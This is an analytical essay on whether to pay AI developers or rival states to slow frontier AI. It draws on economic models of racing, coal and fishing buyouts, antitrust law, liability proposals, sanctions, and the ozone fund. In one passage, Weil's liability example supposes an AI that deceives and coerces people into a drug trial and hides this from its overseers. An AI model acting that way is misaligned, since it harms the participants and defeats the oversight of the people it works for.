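Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, modelled developers that buy compute and divide it between performance and safety. A developer's chance of winning equals its share of the total performance, and a disaster costs every developer something. Performance p and safety s follow two formulas:

p = B × X_p^β

s = A × X_s^α × p^(−θ)

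X_p and X_s are the amounts of compute spent on performance and safety. A and B measure how productive the developer is at each, and α and β measure how strongly the results respond to extra compute. The important parameter, θ, measures how much harder it gets to make a system safe as it becomes more capable. The result, s, is the odds that the developer does not cause a disaster.

If the developers are identical, cheaper compute makes a disaster less likely only when θ is below α/β. Suppose α and β are both 0.5, and a price cut leads every developer to double both kinds of spending. The odds of safety improve by 19% if θ is 0.5, but worsen by 16% if θ is 1.5. In that second case, the extra capability adds more risk than the extra safety work removes, so a tax on compute would do more for safety than a subsidy.

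A very large subsidy to a single developer leaves its rivals unable to compete in practice. The developer can then stop worrying about performance and spend its cheap compute on safety, and the probability of disaster falls towards zero. But a smaller subsidy to the same developer can make a disaster more likely, so a payer that runs out of money halfway could do harm. The result also depends on the developer caring only about winning. A developer that wants a more powerful model for its own sake would keep pursuing performance after its rivals had given up.

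Jensen and colleagues also gave half-price compute to one of two developers when one was twice as productive as the other. If safety became moderately harder as capability grew, subsidizing the leader worked best, because a longer lead reduced the pressure to cut corners. If safety became much harder, the best policy was no subsidy. Subsidizing the laggard could be better when the trade-off between safety and capability was weak. Laggards in the experiment may well have been reckless, and helping them catch up could make the leaders reckless too.

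In the model, the best developer to subsidise depends on how the developers' beliefs differ. If one thinks safety is hard to achieve and the other thinks it trivially easy, subsidising the worried one is better, provided that only the winner can cause a disaster. If their beliefs differ less, that subsidy can backfire. When they differ in how bad they expect a disaster to be, it is often better to subsidise the *less* worried one. That developer sacrifices safety when the race is close and sacrifices less when it has a lead, while the worried developer will not sacrifice as much safety even under pressure. This is a reason to pay less-worried firms that is separate from compensating them.

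Jensen and colleagues found these patterns by solving the model at many parameter values, but did not prove them mathematically. The subsidy also has no conditions, so a developer may spend all of it on performance. A real payer would presumably want a contract that ties the discount to a level of safety, but Jensen and colleagues leave such contracts to later research.

### What a month of delay might cost

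More recent models deal with speed directly. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two profit-seeking firms that can race or pause at any moment while safety knowledge advances at a fixed pace. A disaster becomes possible once the leading firm's capabilities get ahead of that knowledge. The firms race if the risk is low enough, but if it is high enough, they can hold back without payment and constant racing is no longer stable. At intermediate levels of risk, either outcome is possible, so a payer might only need to convince each firm that the other will wait. Secrecy makes this harder, because a firm that can hide its progress for longer can build a bigger lead before its rival responds. At those levels, paying to make the laboratories' progress visible could therefore achieve more than compensating the firms.

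*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) gives numbers that can be used to work out a rough price. In its scenario, three laboratories race from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses top human experts. The danger level, taken from the AI Futures Project, is a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed. The racing laboratories finish in 18 months. A common rule, set to maximise their joint value, would extend the period to 69 months and cut the chance of catastrophe to 6%.

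In this calibration, arriving a month later costs a laboratory about 2.75% of the expected value of its business, if it ignores any gain in safety. Only 0.25% comes from receiving profits later, and the other 2.5% comes from a lower chance of winning the market. If all three laboratories slow down equally, nobody loses ground and only the 0.25% remains. For laboratories worth $1 trillion each, the arithmetic looks like this:

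| | One laboratory slows | All three slow equally |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the first month to each laboratory that slows | $27.5 billion | $2.5 billion |
| Total cost of that month | $27.5 billion | $7.5 billion |
| Chance of catastrophe at the common rule's pace | 57% | 6% |

Paying one laboratory to slow down therefore costs several times as much as paying all three and achieves about a quarter of the benefit. The dollar figures depend on the scenario. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%, the first month's cost to a lone laboratory falls to nearer $6 billion, because Gan infers how much laboratories care about winning from how fast they race, and racing despite a smaller danger implies a weaker desire to win. The model also leaves out customer income during the race and competition from foreign laboratories, so the price of a real delay could be very different. The advantage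 of paying everyone at once depends less on the exact numbers, because an equal delay leaves the laboratories in the same order.

Paying for safety work is less effective without a limit on speed. If all laboratories raised the share of their compute used for safety from 5% to 25%, they would race faster in response, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 54%. With the same share under a common rule, the chance would be about 4%. Gan expects the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September 2026, to have the same weakness because it provides for safety audits but does not limit speed.

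### How Germany bought out its coal plants

Germany has tried a buyout on a large scale. Its 2020 coal exit law used auctions to buy out power stations that burn hard coal, while the government negotiated separately with RWE and LEAG, the two main producers of lignite, a soft brown coal.

In the auctions, owners named the price per megawatt of capacity at which they would stop burning coal, and the Federal Network Agency, the energy regulator, favoured the bids that avoided the most carbon dioxide per euro. In the first round, in September 2020, it accepted 4,788 megawatts for about €317 million, an average of €66,259 per megawatt against a legal maximum of €165,000. Too few owners took part in the third round, in spring 2021, and the average rose to €102,799. The law lowered the maximum over time, to €89,000 by the last round in 2023, and owners who waited too long risked being forced to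 close their plants without compensation.

Prices stayed well below the maximum while owners had to compete with one another. An auction for AI restraint would probably lack that competition. Only a handful of developers work at the frontier, and a payer that wants them all to delay equally needs every one of them to take part, so each could ask for the maximum. The payer would then have to rely mainly on the threat of closure without payment to keep the price down.

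The lignite producers did not have to compete for their payments. The government promised RWE €2.6 billion and LEAG €1.75 billion. RWE had a little under 9,000 megawatts of lignite capacity in the market, so it was promised roughly €300,000 per megawatt, more than four times the average in the first auction. The comparison is not quite fair, because closing a lignite station also creates costs at the mine that supplies it. But the Öko-Institut, a German environmental research institute, calculated in 2020 that the two payments together were about €2 billion too high, because many of the plants would have become unprofitable anyway.

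The European Commission, which polices state subsidies in the European Union, opened an investigation in 2021. It doubted whether the companies could justify claims for profits lost so far in the future. In 2022 RWE agreed to give up lignite by 2030, eight years before the legal deadline, for no extra money, which suggests that the later years were worth less than the negotiators had originally assumed. The Commission approved RWE's €2.6 billion in December 2023.

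LEAG's revised terms deal with this uncertainty better. About €1.2 billion covers fixed costs, such as restoring the land around the mines. The remaining €550 million or so depends on whether later market conditions show that the plants would have made money. An AI developer might claim that a delayed model would have earned tens of billions, and nobody could check. A payer could use the same approach there, covering the cost of idle staff and machines at once and compensating for lost profit later, based on what comparable models earned.

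### Why fishing boats came back

Governments have also paid fishermen to scrap their boats where there were too many boats for the available fish. Clark, Munro and Sumaila (2005), in *Subsidies, Buybacks, and Sustainable Fisheries*, used a mathematical model to show how this can backfire. If owners expect a buyout, they count the future payment as part of the return on a new boat, so they build boats that would otherwise lose money.

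Suppose a boat costs $1 million and will bring in $900,000 over its life, including its scrap value, so building it would lose money. If the owner sees an even chance that the government will one day buy the boat for $300,000 more than its scrap value, the expected return rises to $1.05 million and the boat becomes a good investment. If the buyout happens, the government will be buying a boat that was built only because a buyout was possible.

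Clark, Munro and Sumaila derived this effect in theory. A 2000 review by the US General Accounting Office found a different problem in an actual buyout. After the US government spent about $24 million to remove 79 boats from New England's fishery for cod and similar species, 62 boats that had been idle began to catch those fish. Such leakage would be hard to prevent in AI as well, since a company that isn't training large models today may own enough chips to start.

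Payments for cancelled training runs would create the same moral hazard as the boat buyouts. A payer can reduce this hazard by paying only for projects and computing capacity that existed before it announced the scheme. It also has to convince developers that there won't be a second buyout. That would be difficult in AI, because each new generation of models could give a worried government a reason to pay again.

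### When one developer pays another

In the United States, a payment between competitors would face scrutiny under Section 1 of the Sherman Act, which prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements as illegal without examining their effects, notably agreements between competitors to fix prices, divide up a market or restrict output. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits for competition against the harm.

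The best-known case about paying a rival to wait is *FTC v. Actavis*, which the Supreme Court decided in 2013. Solvay sold AndroGel, a patented testosterone gel, and Actavis wanted to sell a cheaper copy. Solvay sued for patent infringement. In the settlement, Actavis agreed to keep its copy off the market until August 2015, 65 months before the patent expired, and Solvay agreed to pay Actavis an estimated $19 million to $30 million a year for nine years. The companies said the money was for promoting AndroGel to doctors, but the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, said it was for the delay.

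The Court held that such a payment can be unlawful even when the delay ends before the patent does. It told the lower courts to apply the rule of reason and to look closely at the size of the payment. A payment far larger than the legal costs saved or the value of any real services suggests that the patent holder is sharing its monopoly profits with a company that would otherwise have competed with it.

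AI developers would probably be in a weaker position than Solvay, which had a patent that might have allowed it to exclude Actavis altogether. Without such a right, paying a competitor to stay out of a market looks more like the deal in *Palmer v. BRG of Georgia* (1990). A national bar exam preparation company withdrew from Georgia in return for $100 per student and a share of its local competitor's revenue. The Supreme Court held that the agreement was unlawful on its face. If Anthropic paid Meta to stop developing a class of models and kept selling its own, a court might well view the agreement the same way.

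Good intentions would not necessarily help a developer that paid a rival to slow down for safety's sake. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court rejected the argument that competition itself was the danger, and the developer would be making much the same argument.

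The legal objection is therefore strongest when the payer is the party with the most to gain commercially. A donor with no stake in a competing laboratory would be less exposed, and a government can require the pause itself. Felstead (2025) notes in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that firms do not break antitrust law when they pause because a law requires it. A firm that decides alone to pause is also fairly safe, because there is no agreement. The danger is a contract to pause together, which a court could condemn as a restriction of output. Felstead thinks that using an independent auditor with objective tests might persuade a court to apply the rule of reason, but considers even that uncertain. Unless a government organises it, the cheapest arrangement in Gan's model, in which all the laboratories slow down together, therefore faces a serious legal obstacle.

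### The exemption that Felstead proposes

Felstead would amend the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, a US law that protects joint research between competitors. The law guarantees that courts will apply the rule of reason to these joint ventures, and it limits damages to the actual loss, instead of three times that amount, for firms that have notified the authorities. It does not give firms immunity, and it does not cover agreements that restrict the marketing or distribution of products. Felstead reads that restriction as excluding joint pauses in development.

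The amendment would exempt pauses that demonstrably reduce a risk. Each pause would need a time limit and a narrowly defined trigger, such as the discovery of a dangerous new capability. The firms would have to agree on it through a transparent process, and it would be subject to review. Felstead also supports a draft bill from the Law Reform Institute that would exempt exchanges of "information or assistance" intended to prevent or reduce risks from frontier models. The antitrust agencies could help without new legislation by issuing guidance, although private plaintiffs could still sue.

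Neither proposal clearly covers payments. The exception would allow a joint pause, but the act separately excludes agreements that allocate a market between competitors. A buyout in which one firm abandons a product while another keeps selling it could fall under that exclusion. Money might count as "assistance" under the draft bill, but a court could equally read the word to mean technical help. To exempt side payments, lawmakers would need to name them explicitly, and they should probably also require the payer to slow down, so that a firm could not use safety as a pretext for removing a competitor.

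### OpenAI's promise to help a safer rival

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised, without asking for payment, to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) before it did. OpenAI defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. It said it would work out the details case by case, and that a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

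OpenAI never defined which projects would qualify or who would judge their chances. Its promise to help also creates a legal problem. Felstead points out that a company may stop competing on its own, but it can hardly assist a rival without the rival's consent, and that consent could make the arrangement an unlawful agreement to restrict output.

The promise probably no longer stands. Euronews (2026) reported in April 2026 that OpenAI's new statement of principles no longer included it. The Charter, which Willison (2026) traces to April 2018, has some formal protection. In an October 2025 agreement with the California Attorney General (2025), OpenAI agreed that its new for-profit company would publish the Charter as a description of the principles it would use to pursue its mission. But that is a weaker obligation than keeping the promise, and the agreement contains no separate commitment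 to assist a rival. A competitor deciding how far to trust OpenAI should treat the promise as abandoned in practice, even if the old text remains on the company's website.

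## The case for penalties, liability or reciprocal limits instead

Paying for restraint assumes that the party that wants a limit should pay for it. Some critics would instead charge developers for the danger they create. Others would threaten uncooperative states with sanctions or the loss of markets. A third group thinks rivals such as the United States and China should agree on limits that suit them both, without including money or chips in the deal.

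### Who should hold the right

Coase's theorem predicts what two parties will do once the law has given one of them a right, but it does not settle who should get that right. In the worked example, the payer expected 40 units of extra harm if the payee carried on, and the payee expected to gain 6 units by doing so. Because the payee was free to carry on, the payer had to pay it to stop. If the payee instead needed the payer's permission, the payer would want at least 40 units for it and the payee would offer no more than 6, so the payee would pause without being paid.

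| | Developer is free to go ahead | Developer needs permission |
|---|---|---|
| Pause costs the developer 10 | It pauses and receives 6 to 40 | It pauses and receives nothing |
| Pause costs the developer 60 | It goes ahead and pays nothing | It goes ahead and pays 40 to 56 |

The developer makes the same choice in both columns, as Coase predicted, but ends up poorer in the right-hand one. A payer that offers money accepts the premise of the left-hand column, that a developer may expose other people to a risk unless they pay it not to.

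For some dangerous activities, the law already holds people liable for the harm they cause, rather than expecting those at risk to pay them to stop. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil gives the examples of blasting with dynamite and keeping a tiger. Under a rule called strict liability, people who do either must compensate anyone they injure, even if they took reasonable care. Weil would put frontier AI in the same category.

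A rule that required neighbours' permission would let the most frightened one veto any project, however small the actual danger. Liability avoids this problem because a court decides how much the developer owes.

### Charging for near-catastrophes

Ordinary damages compensate victims for harm that has already happened. They cannot deter a catastrophe that would bankrupt the developer or leave no working courts, because nobody could collect. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, proposes that when an AI system causes a small accident that could easily have been far worse, the developer should also pay for the catastrophe it risked.

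His example is a system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It can't recruit enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part and hides this from its overseers. The drug does $100,000 of harm to each of 100 participants, so ordinary damages are $10 million. Suppose the jury also finds that releasing this system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe averaging $1 trillion in harm. The expected harm is $2 billion, so each victim would receive another $20 million, and the developer would pay about 200 times the ordinary damages.

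In AXRP's 2024 podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Weil added a second factor, which is how much the precautions against the actual accident would also have reduced the risk of a catastrophe. The more they would have reduced it, the more he would charge for that type of accident. Developers would then have the most reason to prevent the accidents that most resemble a catastrophe.

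A developer that puts the risk near zero may not fear these damages either. Weil accepts this and gives the example of Meta, whose chief AI scientist at the time, Yann LeCun, did not believe in the extinction risk. He proposes compulsory insurance, with the required cover rising as a model's capabilities become more dangerous. If an insurer saw a 1% chance each year of losing $10 billion on a policy, it would have to charge at least $100 million a year, whatever the developer believed. This is an advantage over side payments, because a sceptical developer has to pay according to the insurer's estimate of the risk instead of being compensated for stopping. Weil was still presenting this combination of strict liability, insurance and extra damages in February 2026, according to Harvard College (2026).

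However, Weil told AXRP that existing insurance policies tend to top out at around $10 billion, which covers roughly 1,000 deaths at the $10 million per life that American regulators use. Insurers also have little to base a price on. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that before insurers can price the risk, regulators must require standard incident reports and records that outsiders can audit. Even then, they think private capital may be unable to insure the wider effects of systems close to AGI.

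The law would have to change too. Weil wants to use punitive damages, but American courts normally award them only for malice or recklessness, and they dislike awards that are many times the actual harm. Estimating that 0.2% would also be hard. Weil replies that every policy for reducing AI risk, including a subsidy, rests on some estimate of the risk, and that a jury would at least have a real failure to examine. Whoever pays for a pause has to estimate the risk before anything has gone wrong.

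Supporters of liability disagree about whether to cap it. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) favours strict but limited liability for a narrow set of catastrophic accidents. The usual precedent is the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which made the operators of American nuclear reactors strictly liable. According to Tran's *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026), operators had to insure themselves for roughly the first $50–65 million, and the government guaranteed compensation beyond that. Weil opposes this model for AI. He argues that engineers know how to make a reactor safe but nobody knows how to make arbitrarily capable AI safe, so developers should carry the whole risk themselves or through private insurers. A cap in effect subsidises going ahead, because the public takes on the worst of the risk.

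### Making rivals share the bill

No AI firm could pay for a large enough disaster. Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, points out that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion by one estimate. He proposes that if a frontier firm causes more damage than it can pay for, the other frontier firms should jointly cover the rest.

Suppose three firms can each pay $1 trillion and one of them causes $4 trillion of damage. The victims would recover at most $1 trillion under ordinary liability, but could recover $3 trillion from all three firms under Friedman's rule. Each firm could then lose up to $1 trillion if a rival caused such an accident, so lowering a rival's chance of causing one by one percentage point would be worth up to $10 billion to the firm.

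Friedman expects the firms to respond by monitoring one another, sharing alignment tools and agreeing on safety practices and outside audits. Liability might also lead them to pay a careless rival to be more careful. He suggests writing an antitrust exemption for safety agreements into the law, which would remove much of the legal risk that Felstead found in joint pauses.

Sharing the cost of a disaster could create moral hazard, since a firm might take more risks if its rivals would help pay for the damage. Friedman's main safeguard is to make the firm that caused the disaster use up its own money first. He isn't sure this is always wise, because foreign competitors might hire the failed firm's staff and buy its assets.

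Dividing the bill among the firms is another difficulty. Friedman's *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs*, a shorter version of the proposal, bases each firm's share on how risky it is, which a formula estimates from figures such as computing power and revenue from AI products. Those figures measure a firm's size better than its care, so a large firm that tested its models thoroughly could owe more than a small, reckless one unless the formula also counted safety work.

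### Beyond the reach of the courts

Supporters of payment reply that no court can impose any of this on a foreign state. Even minor disputes are difficult across borders. Tran cites an Australian mayor who considered suing OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely linked him to a bribery scandal. The claim never went ahead, but it raised questions about which country's courts should hear such a case and which law should apply. Tran thinks a catastrophe would exceed what any single state could remedy, and that the AI arms race makes a binding international agreement on liability unlikely.

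Weil concedes much of this. A treaty under which the United States and China enforced each other's judgments would help, but he accepts that it may not be feasible, and he expects liability to start breaking down if governments nationalise AI. Between states, then, the developer's government holds the right in practice, whether or not it should. A payer who fully accepts the fairness argument could still have to offer Beijing something to get a pause in China.

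Those who favor paying also point out that nobody can collect after a catastrophe. This is a weaker reply, because Weil's plan would collect damages before the catastrophe, provided that smaller accidents come first. In 2024 he saw no strong reason to think such accidents unlikely. The hacking incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 suggest that he was right, although a court would still have to estimate how much worse those incidents might have been. Weil's plan would also fail if the cheapest precautions against small accidents did little to prevent a large one.

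Liability therefore looks better than payment, at least in principle, when the developer is within the government's own jurisdiction. It spares the public the cost, and it doesn't require the developer to be worried about AI risks. It would do very little to restrain a foreign laboratory backed by a powerful state.

### Shutting states out of markets

In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Trager, Harack and colleagues propose putting pressure on governments directly. A new International AI Organization would certify countries whose AI regulation met minimum standards. Certified countries would ban imports of goods made with AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell those countries AI chips. Each country's own regulator would deal with its companies, so a state with leading laboratories could limit how many of their secrets reached foreigners. Poorer countries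 could ask the organisation to do the monitoring for them.

Sanctions are usually hard to sustain because each country would rather leave the cost to the others. The proposal addresses this by making enforcement a condition of certification, so a country that kept trading with an outsider would risk losing its own certificate. Members would then need to act together to stop the sanctions, whereas normally they need to act together to start them.

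Catalini and colleagues want a similar coalition of democracies. It would open the world's largest markets only to AI services proven safe, partly through tamper-proof records of which model did the work. They regard limits on chip exports as "structurally transient", because better algorithms keep reducing the computing power that a dangerous system needs. If they are right, better algorithms will also make chips less valuable as a payment.

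A credible threat reduces the payment needed to secure restraint. If carrying on would also cost the payee in the worked example 20 units in lost trade, it would accept the 10-unit pause without payment. For the 60-unit pause, its demand would fall from 56 to 36, below the payer's limit of 40, so a deal would become possible. Threats and payments can therefore work together, as in the ozone treaty, which combined trade bans with a fund.

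Some general evidence supports using trade in this way. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, cite research finding that treaties were more effective when they concerned trade or finance and included a means of enforcement. They liken certification to the European Union's AI Act, which keeps non-compliant systems out of the EU market. They argue that other states would have a powerful incentive to sign such an agreement if the United States and China adopted it.

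Those who favor paying object that a certification scheme puts little pressure on the United States and China, the countries whose restraint matters most, until they have joined it. Both have enormous home markets and can retaliate. As more factories come to use AI, a ban on goods made with uncertified AI would come close to a ban on all Chinese manufactured goods. It would hurt the importing countries so much that Beijing might doubt they would keep it up. Trager and colleagues also limit their scheme to civilian AI, which leaves a government free to move its most dangerous project into the military.

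American chip controls are the closest thing to a real test of whether penalties can win safety limits. They clearly bother the Chinese government, but there is no public sign that it has offered to accept safety limits in return for their removal. This is weak evidence against penalties, because the US government did not make such limits the condition for lifting the controls. Market exclusion seems more promising against countries without a frontier AI industry. It might even cost the coalition less than subsidised access to AI, although a country that joined under threat would probably be a less willing partner than one that joined for a benefit.

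### Talks and matching limits without payment

Scott Singer, who studies China at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, argued on the eve of the May 2026 summit in Beijing that Washington should reject any trade of chips for safety. In *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (2026), he called a grand bargain "neither realistic nor desirable" and wanted the two governments to talk only about the most extreme risks.

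He is optimistic because both sides now accept that these risks are real. At the Geneva talks in 2024, the Americans brought technical experts, while the Chinese brought foreign policy experts who wanted the export controls lifted. Since then, the Shanghai AI Lab has developed its own tests for extreme risks, and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark called its results similar to his company's. A dangerous model can cause harm anywhere, so each country has its own reasons to want the other's models tested.

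Singer would have the two sides start by sharing testing methods, such as how to organise red teams, the people who deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Each side would withhold the prompts it uses to extract sensitive data, for example, and any specialist biological knowledge that could add to the danger. An exchange like this needs no side payment because both sides gain from it and neither gives up much.

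Matching limits might achieve more than testing. In Gan's model, a laboratory lost only one-eleventh as much from the first month of delay if its rivals slowed down equally. If the same ratio applied to the worked example, a payee that would lose 10 units by pausing alone would lose about 0.9 if the payer paused too. The payee values the pause at 4, so it would agree without being paid.

That ratio comes from a model of firms sharing one market, and states may behave differently. A country that expects to overtake its rival gives up more in a mutual pause than one that expects to stay behind. Still, the calculation suggests that a payer should find out what it could get in return for its own restraint before it offers anything else.

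Supporters of payment can answer that Singer's agenda covers only the least demanding kind of restraint. Two governments may agree to compare tests and then disagree about whether to hold back a model that does badly on them. The Shanghai results show that Chinese researchers are measuring extreme risks, but they are much weaker evidence of what Chinese leaders would give up to reduce those risks. Payment is meant to secure the harder step after testing, for which shared concern about extreme risks may not be enough.

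### How a payment can speed up a rival

Singer rejects the chip trade without much argument. The usual objection is that chips directly strengthen the programme the payer wants to slow down. Cash can do the same more slowly, since a laboratory that has paused one project can spend the money on engineers and data centres for the next.

Suppose a laboratory is 24 months away from a dangerous system and a payer buys a six-month pause. If the money lets the laboratory work 25% faster afterwards, the remaining work takes 19.2 months and the system arrives in month 25.2, so the payer has bought a delay of about five weeks. If the laboratory works a third faster, the system arrives in month 24, the same as without the deal, even though the laboratory kept every promise.

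The faster rival may also make the payer's own companies less careful. In an example Weil describes, Meta releases a model openly, Chinese laboratories learn from it and move closer to the frontier, and OpenAI responds by speeding up and taking less care. If OpenAI's system then caused harm, Meta would not be liable, so liability law has no remedy for this kind of damage. A payment that helped a Chinese laboratory could lead American companies to react the same way.

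Advocates of payment reply that the payer should offer metered access to a model, or to computing time in its own data centres, and withdraw it after a breach. This deals well with a payee that breaks its promise but does less about the laboratory in the example, which kept its promises and still finished on time.

A capable model could write code and plan experiments for a laboratory about to resume work. Its answers can also be used to train a rival model, as in the copying that the White House complained of in May 2026. Metered access would be safe only if the provider controlled what the recipient used the model for, as well as how much. Access to narrower systems, such as those for weather forecasting or medical imaging, would be less dangerous, but the recipient would presumably accept less restraint in return.

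### Would China see a need for a deal?

Plan A depends on Beijing wanting to escape a race it expects to lose. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* questions whether it will. The essay puts the American lead in AI models at perhaps eight months and lists many other technologies in which China is ahead, including batteries, electricity generation and industrial robots. China would want the deal only if the American lead lasted, if it was big enough to bring general dominance, and if Chinese leaders recognised this in time. If each condition independently had a 70% chance of being met, all three would be met only about a third of the time.

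The deal would also create a danger for both countries, because either might destroy the other's data centres in a dispute unrelated to AI. A sceptical government would find that danger more concrete than the one the deal is supposed to prevent.

Replying to the essay, one of Plan A's authors conceded that the argument for China's interest in a deal would be much weaker if China caught up, or if it failed to see that a gap of a few months could be fatal. The author added that the United States would then be more likely to want a deal, since the side that is falling behind generally has more reason to bargain. That may be true, but a confident and reluctant China could then demand a lot from an eager United States. It would probably want chips and algorithms most, and those are the concessions most likely to speed up its work.

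### The facts in dispute

Evidence cannot settle whether people should have to buy their safety from those who endanger it. But people who dislike the principle might still pay to avert a catastrophe, and critics with no objection to it might refuse because they think the money would be wasted, so their disagreement is largely about facts.

Supporters and opponents of payment disagree partly about the price. Supporters expect to find a sum that they could afford and the recipient would accept, while opponents suspect that the potential gains from AI are too large for any such sum to exist. They also disagree about whether payment would encourage threats. If it creates a strong incentive for extortion, it could increase the risk it was meant to reduce, and a firm policy of refusing to pay would be safer.

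Singer's argument depends on additionality. If both governments already fear the extreme risks, a payer could pay for restraint that it would have received for nothing. Payers think they would get testing for nothing, but not long delays or abandoned capabilities.

Verification is a problem for every approach, including certification, because inspectors must be able to tell whether a laboratory has paused. Failures matter more with payments, since an undetected cheat keeps both the money and the lead. The payee also has to worry about whether the payer is reliable. It may have to hold back for ten years or more, and in that time the government that promised to pay could lose an election, run short of money or decide that it no longer needs the deal.

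## Can a price be agreed? The record of the ozone fund

Since 1991, richer countries have used the Multilateral Fund of the 1987 Montreal Protocol to pay poorer ones to give up chemicals that damage the ozone layer. The two sides have agreed on prices for thousands of projects, so governments have more practice at paying for this kind of restraint than for almost any other. But most of those projects replaced a chemical with something that did the same job, so anyone paying for AI limits needs to know what the prices covered before copying the method.

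### How India and China came to join

The 1987 treaty required its richer members to halve their use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), cheap gases that manufacturers put into refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam. Developing countries had ten extra years to comply, but India and China still did not join. Both used few CFCs per person and expected to need far more as their people bought refrigerators.

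The members met in London in June 1990 to tighten the treaty. According to the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP)'s *Report of the 2nd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (1990), the 60 countries that had joined accounted for more than 90% of the production and use of the chemicals. Mostafa Tolba, who ran UNEP, told them this was not enough. About 100 countries had still not joined, including two that were industrialising quickly and together had over a third of the world's people. He argued that those countries needed "incentives to leapfrog the CFC phase".

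Developing countries that had already joined were unhappy too. One delegate said his country had turned investors away because of its CFC quota. Others worried that the few companies making substitutes would charge whatever they liked.

The payers made part of their money depend on who joined. The British prime minister, Margaret Thatcher, offered at least $9 million, rising to $15 million if other major consumers joined. The meeting did the same for the whole fund. UNEP's *Annex IV* set the first three-year budget at $160 million, with up to $80 million more "when more countries become Parties". The text names no countries, but negotiators generally understood the extra money as $40 million for China and $40 million for India. The Los Angeles Times (1990) reported that the United States was to pay a quarter of the total.

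The Indian delegate said the new text met many of her country's concerns and that she would recommend signing it. China's delegate promised to recommend ratification. A year later China announced that it would join, and the members raised the fund to $200 million (written answer to the British parliament, Hansard, *HC Deb 27 June 1991 vol 193 c518W*, 1991). India joined in 1992.

A conditional top-up of this kind is cheap to offer, since the payer keeps the money if the holdout stays away. It also shows the holdout what its membership is worth to the others. But the payers were nervous about setting a precedent, and one major contributor, unnamed in the record, insisted that the fund should not serve as one for other negotiations.

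### From a factory's costs to a payment

UNEP's *Decision II/8*, the London decision that set up the fund, committed it to meeting "all agreed incremental costs" of developing countries that complied. The word "incremental" limits payment to the extra cost of complying, and "agreed" gives the payers a say in each payment.

A developing country qualifies if it used less than 0.3 kilograms of the main chemicals per person a year. The other members contribute in proportion to their United Nations dues. They must give this money on top of their existing aid, so that a country receiving a grant for a factory does not lose other aid, such as a hospital grant.

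The government of a qualifying country surveys which industries use the chemicals, then develops projects with an international agency, usually the World Bank, UNEP, the United Nations Development Programme or the United Nations Industrial Development Organization (UNIDO). Each project's costs must fit a list that the members agreed in London and later refined. The list covers new or converted equipment, patents and royalties, retraining, research to adapt a technology to local conditions, more expensive raw materials, and the early retirement of a plant that makes the chemicals. Applicants must subtract whatever the change saves them.

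Suppose a refrigerator factory uses 100 tonnes of CFCs a year and wants to switch to another gas. Its claim might look like this:

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| New equipment for filling and insulating the refrigerators | $900,000 |
| Licence, trials and retraining | $200,000 |
| Dearer materials during the changeover | $150,000 |
| Lower energy bills | −$50,000 |
| Incremental cost | $1,200,000 |

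That comes to $12 for each kilogram of annual use that the project ends. In the 1990s the fund's ceiling for makers of domestic refrigerators was $13.76 a kilogram, so this claim would have passed. A factory that asked for $20 would have had to pay the difference itself. Because many factories did nearly the same thing, the fund could tell when one asked for too much.

An executive committee decides on the claims, with seven members from the paying countries and seven from the receiving ones. The first committee included the United States, the Soviet Union and Japan among the payers and Brazil, Egypt and Mexico among the recipients. If the members can't reach a consensus, a decision needs two-thirds of the votes and a majority within each group, so neither group can impose a price on the other. The committee still meets twice a year. At a meeting in 2026 it approved 43 UNIDO projects in 22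 countries for $14 million, or about $330,000 each, according to Zawya's *United Nations Industrial Development Organization (UNIDO) secures funding for 43 projects*.

The committee also closed a loophole that had caused problems in the fishing-boat buyouts. It refuses to pay for converting factory capacity installed after July 1995, so nobody can profit by building a CFC factory and then asking for money to convert it. It later set cut-off dates for newer groups of chemicals.

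In the late 1990s the committee began funding agreements that covered whole industries instead of paying factory by factory. Under these agreements, a government accepts a ceiling on production or use that falls each year. The committee releases the next payment after an auditor checks that the country stayed below the ceiling. If the country exceeds it, the committee can withhold the money or reduce it by a set amount for each excess kilogram.

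### The price of China's CFC plants

The largest early deal was with China, which by 1999 made more CFCs than any other country because the rich countries had stopped. In March of that year the committee agreed to pay China $150 million to close its entire CFC industry. China would make no more than about 45,000 tonnes in 1999, less in each following year, and none from 2010. It would receive $20 million at the start and $13 million in each of the next ten years. The total price was about $3.30 per kilogram of yearly output.

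The World Bank sent auditors to the plants before the committee released each payment. They compared production figures with purchases of raw materials, because a plant that hid some of its CFCs would also have had to hide the carbon tetrachloride used to make them. In July 2007 China closed five of its last six plants, two and a half years ahead of schedule. The sixth stayed open to supply makers of asthma inhalers.

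This deal is closer to an AI buyout than the refrigerator project is, because China was giving up production and its plants would lose their profits. But those profits were fairly easy to estimate, because the plants had accounts going back years, their product had a market price, and nearly all their customers were due to stop buying it by 2010. China also kept the industries that used CFCs. A refrigerator maker that switched gases went on selling refrigerators, and Chinese firms could move into making the substitutes.

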